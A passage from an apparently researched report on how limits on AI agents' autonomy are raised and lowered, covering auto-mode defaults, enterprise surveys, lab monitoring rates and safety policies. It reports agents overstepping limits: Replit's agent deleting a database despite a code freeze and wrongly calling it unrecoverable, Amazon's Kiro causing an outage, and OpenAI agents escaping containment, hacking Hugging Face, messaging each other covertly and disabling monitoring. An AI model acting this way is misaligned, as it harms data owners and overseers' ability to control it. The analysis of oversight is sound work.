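In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, again for new sessions on individual and team plans. Administrators of large organizations would get an email before their default changed. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to improve auto mode across its products, but the published figures cover only Claude Code. They may not apply to an email assistant, whose mistakes are harder to undo than a coding agent's.

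Some of this automatic approval had already reached other products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. When Claude was set to ask for approval, it still created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had cleared the action. The user received no notice of this. A draft does little harm, but a firm cannot tell how well its approval rule works if the product sometimes skips approval without telling anyone. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

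### What the developer gains

Anthropic sells the use of its models, so it can gain when agents run for longer. An agent waiting for approval uses almost no tokens. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also says that teams and large organizations that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This benefits customers if the extra code is worth having and the adopters were not already more productive.

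Customers who pay by the token may spend more when they delegate more. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Baumann and colleagues estimate that 100 lines of finished code cost a median of $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly everything and $0.92 when the programmer and the agent shared the work. These estimates compare ways of working rather than approval settings, but they show how a seller of tokens can earn more when a programmer hands over the whole job.

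The incentive is weaker on plans with a fixed monthly fee, where extra use costs Anthropic money until the customer moves to a more expensive plan. The default changed on those plans before it did for customers who pay by use, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the second model's tokens. Anthropic also risks its reputation if its agent destroys customers' data, but most of the direct damage falls on the customer or on other people.

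In the earlier model, a deployer raised its cap because it kept the profit and bore only part of the harm. A developer has a similar incentive when it chooses the default for thousands of deployers. This doesn't make its safety figures wrong. Outside firms ran several of the tests, and Anthropic published the 17% miss rate even though it was unlikely to help sales. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented examples and helped reduce its misses on them from 12% to 7%. But Anthropic commissioned the tests and decided what to publish, and a company with an interest in longer runs is unlikely to look as hard for evidence that the old default was better as for evidence that the new one is.

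A deployer can keep tighter limits than the default. In Vorwerck's article, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. All three firms use auto mode for most of their work and restrict it where mistakes are hard to undo. But Anthropic chose them as success stories, so we can't tell from these examples how common such care is.

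### Trust, habit and better models

Users of other developers' agents have loosened the agents' limits too, which suggests the pattern is not unique to Claude Code. At OpenAI, most of the tokens staff use in the Codex desktop app now come from sessions in Auto-review, and those sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than manual ones. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. Auto-review allowed 713 of them, and the agent had to stop and ask a person only three times.

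Cursor, whose code editor includes an agent, has also changed its default. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's manual, lists automated review as the default by June 23. Cursor also encouraged existing users to switch. One of them, Paul_Boudreaux, complained in *Run mode not respected* that a pre-ticked box in an approval request had changed the setting for all later work. In reply, the company called the box "an intentional nudge" but conceded that the request had not made the user's consent clear enough.

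Gergely reports a much faster change in Cursor's usage data. Within a month, the share of Cursor users who let agents save finished changes to a project without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40%. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared at about the same time, so better models are a plausible cause.

Anthropic had drawn a different conclusion from its February data, in which the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. It took this as a sign that users were building trust and that the product was improving. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code records from many companies, did not find smooth growth in the spring. With Opus 4.6, the longest turns held steady at 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they spiked above 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, then settled near 90. Turn length is also a poor measure of trust. One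 agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

There is some evidence that the user affects how much an agent does even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task on a five-point scale. Each message from a novice set off about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. However, the ratings measure knowledge of the subject rather than experience with the agent, and experts may write instructions that take longer to carry out.

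Habit probably plays a part too, since the testers' vigilance fell within a single session, before the model could have improved. All of these causes appear together in one company's records of one product, because a person with 750 sessions has seen more good work than a beginner, has clicked "approve" many more times and may be using a newer model. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the cap, since trust based on a good record and a better model are both reasons to raise a limit, while habit is not.

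A developer could separate the causes by randomly assigning new users to different starting modes and following them for months on one model. The next best test is the August change, which altered the default for a large number of users on a single day. But Anthropic published its figures a week before that change, so they don't include how many people went back to approving each action.

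## Surveys and incident reports on firms that loosen or tighten limits

Usage records show programmers giving their coding agents more freedom, but the records cover only individuals and a handful of products. Surveys and news reports cover whole firms, some of which tightened their agents' limits again in 2026. If firms reliably lower caps after damage or rising bills, an adjustable cap is safer than it would appear from calculating the effect of repeated increases alone.

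### A sudden fall in one survey

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, regularly surveys its readers and a panel about the AI their employers use. It asks whether agents may change production systems (the live systems that customers and staff depend on) when the changes have passed automated tests but no person has reviewed them.

In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organizations run autonomous agents said they let the agents make certain production changes without human approval or were building toward it within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, as Plumb reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

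| August answer | All 140 respondents | Those with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building toward it within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Unsure | 2% | 2% |
| Do not run autonomous agents | 16% | – |

The 56% includes both firms that have removed the reviewer for low-risk work and firms that only plan to. Some or all of the fall could therefore come from firms that dropped their plans, without taking away any permission an agent already had.

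The sample is also small. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organizations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. These respondents volunteered rather than being chosen at random, and different people answered each month.

People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, but this difference does not explain the fall. They were more permissive than average in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Among them alone, the proportion that allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them fell from 88% to 61%.

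The August respondents probably came from a somewhat different set of firms, though. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, and large organizations rarely adopt software that quickly.

June's survey adds to the doubt, because the results vary so much from month to month that they are a poor guide to any single month's change. According to Machine Learning Times, two-thirds of organizations in June allowed unreviewed changes or were working toward them. The comparable August figure is lower either way, at 47% if the June figure is a share of all respondents and 56% if it covers only firms with agents.

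The share of respondents who expected human review to grow most among their investments in reliability over the next year barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. This is compatible with the rise in support for human approval, because firms that keep their current reviewers may not need to spend more. But it suggests that few firms were preparing to add reviewers as their agents' work grew.

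### A year of loosening in another

In another survey, published in October 2026, 70% of respondents said that AI at their organizations could now make and act on decisions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 84% claimed to know in general how their AI systems reach data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Some 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

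The survey, published by the security company Illumio, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Illumio sells software that divides a network into separate zones, so that an intruder or a faulty agent in one zone cannot reach the others. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent with that power might widen another agent's access, or its own, without breaking any rule. The survey also found that 56% of respondents were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year before.

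Illumio gains if readers conclude that agents have too much access, and it chose what to ask. That is no reason to reject the figures, but the 70% is skewed toward loosening because it counts every firm that has loosened at least one thing, including a firm that loosened one approval and tightened three others.

For the same reason, both surveys can be right. A firm might let an agent reset passwords without approval, which it would not have done a year ago, and also decide to keep a person in charge of changes to its website. That firm would count toward both Illumio's 70% and VentureBeat's 42%.

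Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that firms seldom go back and tighten an agent's limits because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Firms plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, he said, "but that day rarely comes". These firms reverse graduated autonomy by granting wide access first and planning to narrow it later. Only a quarter of Illumio's respondents named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

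Some firms could not enforce a spending limit if they set one. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, in which 21% tracked agents' spending only afterwards, for example by reading logs. Another 30% used budget caps or throttling built into their software, and 25% had written their own programs to intercept runaway agents.

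The remaining quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which makes a runaway agent less expensive but does not stop it. The four answers add up to about 100%, so each respondent apparently gave only one. If so, only 55% named a method designed to cut an agent off. Firms with at least 10,000 employees did only slightly better than the rest, with 18% relying on after-the-fact monitoring compared with 23%.

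### Whether failures lead firms to tighten

In August, 61% of VentureBeat's respondents whose organizations test AI before deployment said an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed customers within the past year. VentureBeat's July report, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, found that firms misled by a test in this way were the most likely to remove people from the process.

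This may reflect which firms have failures more than how firms react to them, because a firm that gives its agents a lot of freedom gives them more chances to fail in front of customers. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to question the same firms before and after a failure, which a survey with new respondents every month cannot do.

Other surveys suggest that agents often overstep and that firms rarely stop using them as a result. TechInformed reports that, in a survey of 202 large firms by the consultancy Enterprise Management Associates, 65% had an agent act outside its intended scope or authorized access. This had a measurable impact at 29% of the firms, and 36% caught the problem in time. The survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, sells protection against such agents. In a separate survey, only 2.5% of organizations had paused deployment over risk or governance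 concerns, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*. But a firm could respond less drastically by removing one permission and continuing to use the agent. Individual incidents show more of what firms change.

#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, whose AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted a database of business executives' contact details.

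*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post quoting *Fast Company*'s account, explains that the app and its database were both inside Replit. The agent's access came with the product, so Lemkin never had to decide whether to let it into the live database. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the software evidently did not enforce it. The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, but he recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported.

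Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases, where the agent works, from production databases. According to The Stack, Masad intended this separation to prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the live code.

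Replit, which tightened the limit here, was the agent's supplier, not its deployer. A supplier's change can protect thousands of customers at once, including those who would never have thought to ask for it. The planning mode, however, helps only users who choose it. These reports date from the days after the incident, so they show what Replit promised and began, but not whether the separation stayed in place.

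#### Amazon's Kiro agent

Amazon gave its own engineers a coding agent called Kiro. The *Financial Times* reported in 2026 that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers use, and the outage lasted 13 hours. An Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

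Amazon disputes much of this. It blames a role misconfigured with overly broad permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person working by hand. It says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also says a second AI-related outage in the *Financial Times* report did not affect AWS.

The two accounts largely agree that the agent worked with the permissions of the engineer using it, and that those permissions were broader than they should have been. Kiro asks before acting by default, an AWS spokesperson told The Stack, but users configure which actions it can take. A limit on the engineer's role would have applied whether a person or an agent gave the commands.

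After the outage, AWS required a colleague's review for production access. The *Financial Times* reported that a second person's approval was normally required even before the outage, so the firm may have mostly restored a limit that its use of agents had bypassed. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a colleague or whether the rule covers access by agents. Amazon's statement came only months after the outage, so it cannot show whether the rule has lasted.

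#### Three months of "controlled friction"

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" in changes to the most important systems. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI.

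Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. If so, narrowing the agent's permissions would not have helped, because the damage came from an engineer acting on its advice. A second reviewer might have prevented it.

Amazon's tightening was set to last 90 days. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that it covered about 335 systems and was meant to give the company time to strengthen longer-term safeguards. It began in March, so it would have expired in June unless Amazon extended it or replaced it with a permanent measure.

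In all three incidents, the firm acted only after the damage was done. Lemkin's data could be restored and Amazon's shoppers could come back later, so these firms could recover from their mistakes and learn from them. If confidential records had leaked, tightening limits afterward would not have undone the leak.

### Spending limits that came down

Firms also tighten limits because of cost, not only because of damage. Several large companies spent a year urging staff to use as much AI as possible, then cut back when they saw the bills. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. By June 2026 Amazon had scrapped its ranking. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart among the firms that had started to limit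 use.

Uber used up its AI budget for the year in about four months. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that it then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent. Spending on one agent doesn't count toward the limit on another, so an engineer who uses two can spend $3,000 a month.

Apple lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and was considering $100 for some teams, according to *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle. The $200 limit still allows $4,000 in a month of 20 working days.

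Apple and Uber both make exceptions to their limits on employee AI spending. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Cuts Employee AI Budgets, With Further Reductions Planned*, notes that Apple allows them for heavier users, and *Uber caps employee AI spending after blowing through budget in four months* (2026) mentions that staff can exceed the cap in certain cases. The people most likely to hit a limit are then also the most likely to be allowed to exceed it, which makes the budget soft in Kornai's sense.

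The software company Databricks sets no ceiling on its engineers' AI budgets, according to 张's article *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A firm has no financial reason to cap token use if it believes the extra work is worth more than the tokens cost.

These cuts confirm that firms hold down costs they pay themselves, one of the private reasons for restraint discussed earlier. They are weaker evidence that firms limit harm to others, since a cheaper agent can still delete a database if its access hasn't changed.

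Agents can do more work under the same spending limit if the cost per request falls. In August, Uber reported that its weekly agent requests had grown to 9.4 times February's level, while its total AI spending had been flat since April. *尽管使用量激增，优步仍削减人工智能成本* (2026), a Sina Finance news item in Chinese on Uber's figures, adds that the cost per thousand requests had fallen by nearly 34% from its April peak. If requests make up most of the bill, the same spending at that lower cost pays for about 50% more requests (1/0.66 ≈ 1.5). Agents were also submitting more than 70% of Uber's code changes.

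### Direction without size

The budget cuts show that firms lower caps as well as raise them. The fall in VentureBeat's figures is less certain and may be a dip in a longer rise. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), a survey by a firm that sells advice on adopting AI, 61% of business leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them.

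None of these surveys measures how much authority agents have in total, because each counts a firm once, however many agents it runs. Suppose 100 firms run ten agents each and 75 of the firms allow unreviewed changes, so 750 agents work without review. A month later, only 56 firms allow unreviewed changes, but each now runs 20 agents, so 1,120 agents work without review. The share of firms allowing unreviewed changes has fallen by about a quarter, while the number of agents working without review has risen by about half.

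The surveys are just as vague about harm. In the Cequence survey, 29% of firms reported a measurable impact, which could mean anything from a lost afternoon's work to lost customer records. Incident reports give more detail but cover only failures that became public, and a firm that later restores a permission has no reason to announce it. To measure how much firms change their agents' limits, a researcher would need several years of records showing each agent's settings, what it did and the damage its mistakes caused, and most of those records belong to the deployers.

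## How AI companies change the limits on their own agents

Companies that train AI models also deploy agents in their own research, and they have unusually strong reasons to raise those agents' caps. An agent that speeds up research helps build the next model, and as agents take over more of the work, each remaining human approval accounts for more of the delay. These companies also have better means of restricting agents than a deployer such as a dental firm, since they control the model, the computers it runs on and the software that monitors it.

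### How much work agents have taken over

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, whose report gave the 26% figure cited earlier, call the transfer of AI research and development to agents "Handoff". It covers the work itself, its review, and decisions such as which experiments to run or whether to release a model.

Agents already do most of the research and engineering work. About 30,000 of them were doing this work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. In OpenAI's research organization, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every workday a person put in.

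Such counts probably overstate what the agents contribute, since an agent can run for hours or write thousands of lines without achieving much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain.

The 26% figure comes closer to measuring autonomy. To produce it, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a six-level scale, from no involvement to full autonomy.

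An agent "leads" at the second-highest level, which means it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at this level or the one below, where agents do large pieces under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously on anything the company measured.

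People still approve the results of the work that Claude leads, but they no longer make most of the decisions along the way. Better models explain at least part of this change. On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. An agent with this kind of record would earn more freedom under graduated autonomy, but Claude itself judged both its success and its autonomy.

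### What people still review

Anthropic has one system that checks agents' actions before they happen and another that reads transcripts (records of what an agent did) afterwards. According to IT之家, the first system blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or more than 20,000. The second flags one or two transcripts in every thousand and passes the most urgent to people. Pistillo and colleagues estimate the total from these rates.

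| Anthropic's agents, per week | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by an AI monitor | about 100,000 |
| Reviewed by a person | about 50 |

People review about one transcript in one or two million. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions went to further review.

Fifty transcripts a week is a small number to review, even if the monitor chooses them perfectly. Nobody could read 50 million a week, and 50 well-chosen ones may reveal more than 50,000 chosen at random. But if one transcript in a million contained a serious problem, there would be 50 to 100 of them every week, and the reviewers could fall behind even with no false alarms. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 flags. Reviewing them at the usual pace would take about two years, although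 a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

Little is known about how well the reviewers perform. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. US airport security tests its staff this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands was a similar test, but it used hired testers rather than the people who watch its own agents.

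The monitors also miss some activity altogether. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic's acknowledgment that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

### Computing power that agents can spend as they choose

People at these companies still set the general direction of research and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. Anthropic thinks people's advantage for now lies in judging which problems matter and which results to trust. That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the model's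 suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, the results show that the models improved but not that they choose better than people in general.

In one Anthropic project, people set only the direction of the research. In April 2026, the company gave a group of agents the problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, along with a way to score their results. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two researchers who worked for about a week closed 23%. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

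The agents used about $18,000 of computing power and largely decided how to spend it, because they designed the experiments. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents can allocate without a person's approval. AI research depends on running experiments, so an agent with many ideas but no computing power can do little with them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than AI companies do today.

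What an agent can do with more computing power also depends on its job. An agent that makes code run faster can affect only a model's efficiency, while one that designs and tests new models could influence how the next generation is trained and evaluated, so a hidden flaw in its goals might pass to its successors. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring computing power together with autonomy, and worry most about agents that have a lot of both.

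The proposed measure includes groups of agents that can coordinate, because a limit on each agent would not be enough. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents could spend $100 a day as it liked, together they could spend $3 million a day.

AI companies have no common standard for reporting how they change the limits on their own agents. Anthropic has published how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research, but an agent could control all or none of either part. OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at different kinds of research task, but not how autonomously they work. The growth from under 1% to 26% could have occurred whether each agent's budget stayed constant or grew tenfold, so nobody outside the company can use it to work out how the caps have changed.

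#### Apollo's case for regulation and the companies' reply

Apollo argues for regulation in its report, asking the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a reporting standard, and independent assessors or the government to check what companies report. Apollo might gain from such a rule because it does this kind of work, and has tested the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. But the report's figures come mostly from the companies' own publications. Its warning that Handoff could be complete in 2027 or 2028 also relies on the companies' forecasts, which may be too early or too late.

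The companies do not claim that any one safeguard is enough. OpenAI describes four layers: training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring for anything the others miss. It monitors all internal use of its most advanced models with tools. By default, its staff must also use Auto-review, the automated reviewer described earlier, when they work with the coding agent Codex.

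Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. They could also check a cap that the public cannot see. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. They point to METR's recent assessment of AI research at Anthropic, in which most of the decisive evidence was redacted and a planned check of the computing power devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

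### OpenAI cuts its agents' access

In 2026 OpenAI sharply lowered some of its agents' limits after an incident in July, during an internal test of its models' hacking skills. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so partly through an internal service for software packages, which they also used to leave messages for each other.

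OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then let jobs resume one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as a further reason that its forthcoming Astra model showed signs of a critical level of hacking ability.

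Containment failed again on September 20, when an agent training on an information-search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

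A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If that rule applied here, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. But in its incident report, OpenAI links the pause to the September 20 escape. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

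#### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI lost eleven days of its most important work to the September pause. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. In August, it had already reported "great cost and delays" to its research from stricter security. OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

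OpenAI accepted these costs, while Anthropic, its closest rival, did not pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic's safeguards had also failed. TechSpot notes that the company has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

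OpenAI held back alone, which the competition game described earlier would not predict, because the incidents had changed its incentives. Agents that can get out of a test can damage OpenAI's own systems, and by September the company also faced a Senate investigation over the break-in at Hugging Face. Like Replit and Amazon, OpenAI cut its agents' access after their failures had begun to harm the company.

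#### How far the new limits reach

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, October 2026). It surrounds each job with a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a barrier between the whole cluster and the internet. It also has its strongest models attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find these gaps itself than to learn of them from a victim, but they suggest that nobody should rely on the barriers to limit an agent's impact.

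OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also halts the output if the system itself fails. This reduces d, the time during which an agent can go on doing harm, but most of that time usually passes before anyone decides to stop the agent. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and the teams could spend another 30 investigating, so d might still be an hour. To shorten this delay, the company's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

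These limits apply while a model is in research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next. Once staff start using the model for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI recognizes this step as a major change in risk, and from then on relies less on containment and more on monitoring and the model's own good behavior.

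The caps therefore still rise for a model that passes the review. OpenAI has lowered the early caps and requires a formal decision before each increase, much as the World Economic Forum advises, but it also decides what counts as passing. A company that has rebuilt its research systems to work offline is less likely to reverse that change casually than an office manager is to edit a spending limit, but nothing in the design prevents the company from reversing it.

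### What written policies require

AI companies also publish policies that state in advance when they will add safeguards. These policies could limit the companies' own discretion if the companies follow them even when that becomes expensive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

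#### The clause about rivals

The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

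The reasoning works best for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than they used to. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents safer. If another company's agent breaks into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents can still do the same, and a second poorly contained agent adds to the risk. A company that applied the framework's conditions honestly would struggle to use the clause to justify higher caps for its internal agents.

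Shapiro, a marketing executive who wrote about the clause for the site AiNews.com, objects that the clause makes safety standards depend on what others choose to do. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay ahead of its rival's offers little protection if the rival has almost none. Most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Still, a company that has to announce a weaker standard may hesitate to adopt one, and outsiders at least learn that the limit has changed, while the dental firm's suppliers were given no such notice.

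#### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it thinks all leading developers should do, and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. It also introduced regular risk reports. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

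That may be true, but the same argument leads each firm in the competition game to raise its cap. The old policy would have been most useful when keeping it would hurt Anthropic most. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintains its commitment to scaling AI safely has not changed. That claim is consistent with the policy change if the commitment is to a goal, but not if it is to a fixed rule about when to stop.

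#### What the policies say about agents' caps

Both policies are mainly about what a model can do, not the limits a company sets on its agents. An AI company could double the computing power its research agents control, or stop requiring approval for their experiments, without any model reaching a new threshold. In the earlier notation, the policies respond to changes in the model that raise f(c) at a given cap c, but often leave the choice of c to the company.

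Companies sometimes restrict what a model's agents can do internally because the model may have crossed a written capability threshold. On August 7, before any release of Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might have critical hacking abilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and evaluation, and applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model. Many jobs remained paused until they met the new standard.

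One threshold in Anthropic's policy, the point at which AI dramatically accelerates progress in AI, is more directly relevant to research agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company has announced it may reach this point soon. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but has not yet named them. A published list of these decisions, covering for instance large training runs and any weakening of the monitoring, would be the closest thing to a fixed limit on its agents' authority, though Anthropic could still revise it.

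Even a fixed list would depend on people making up their own minds. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly told to favor. They suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among the real ones and report how many of the flawed ones the people in charge reject.

OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. Some of its later proposals are stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work toward. Because a company can loosen its own policy as well as tighten it, a published policy helps outsiders predict the company's conduct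 but doesn't guarantee it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. It leaves the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires, to the separate Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can change those extra practices without asking anyone.

### Calls to slow down together

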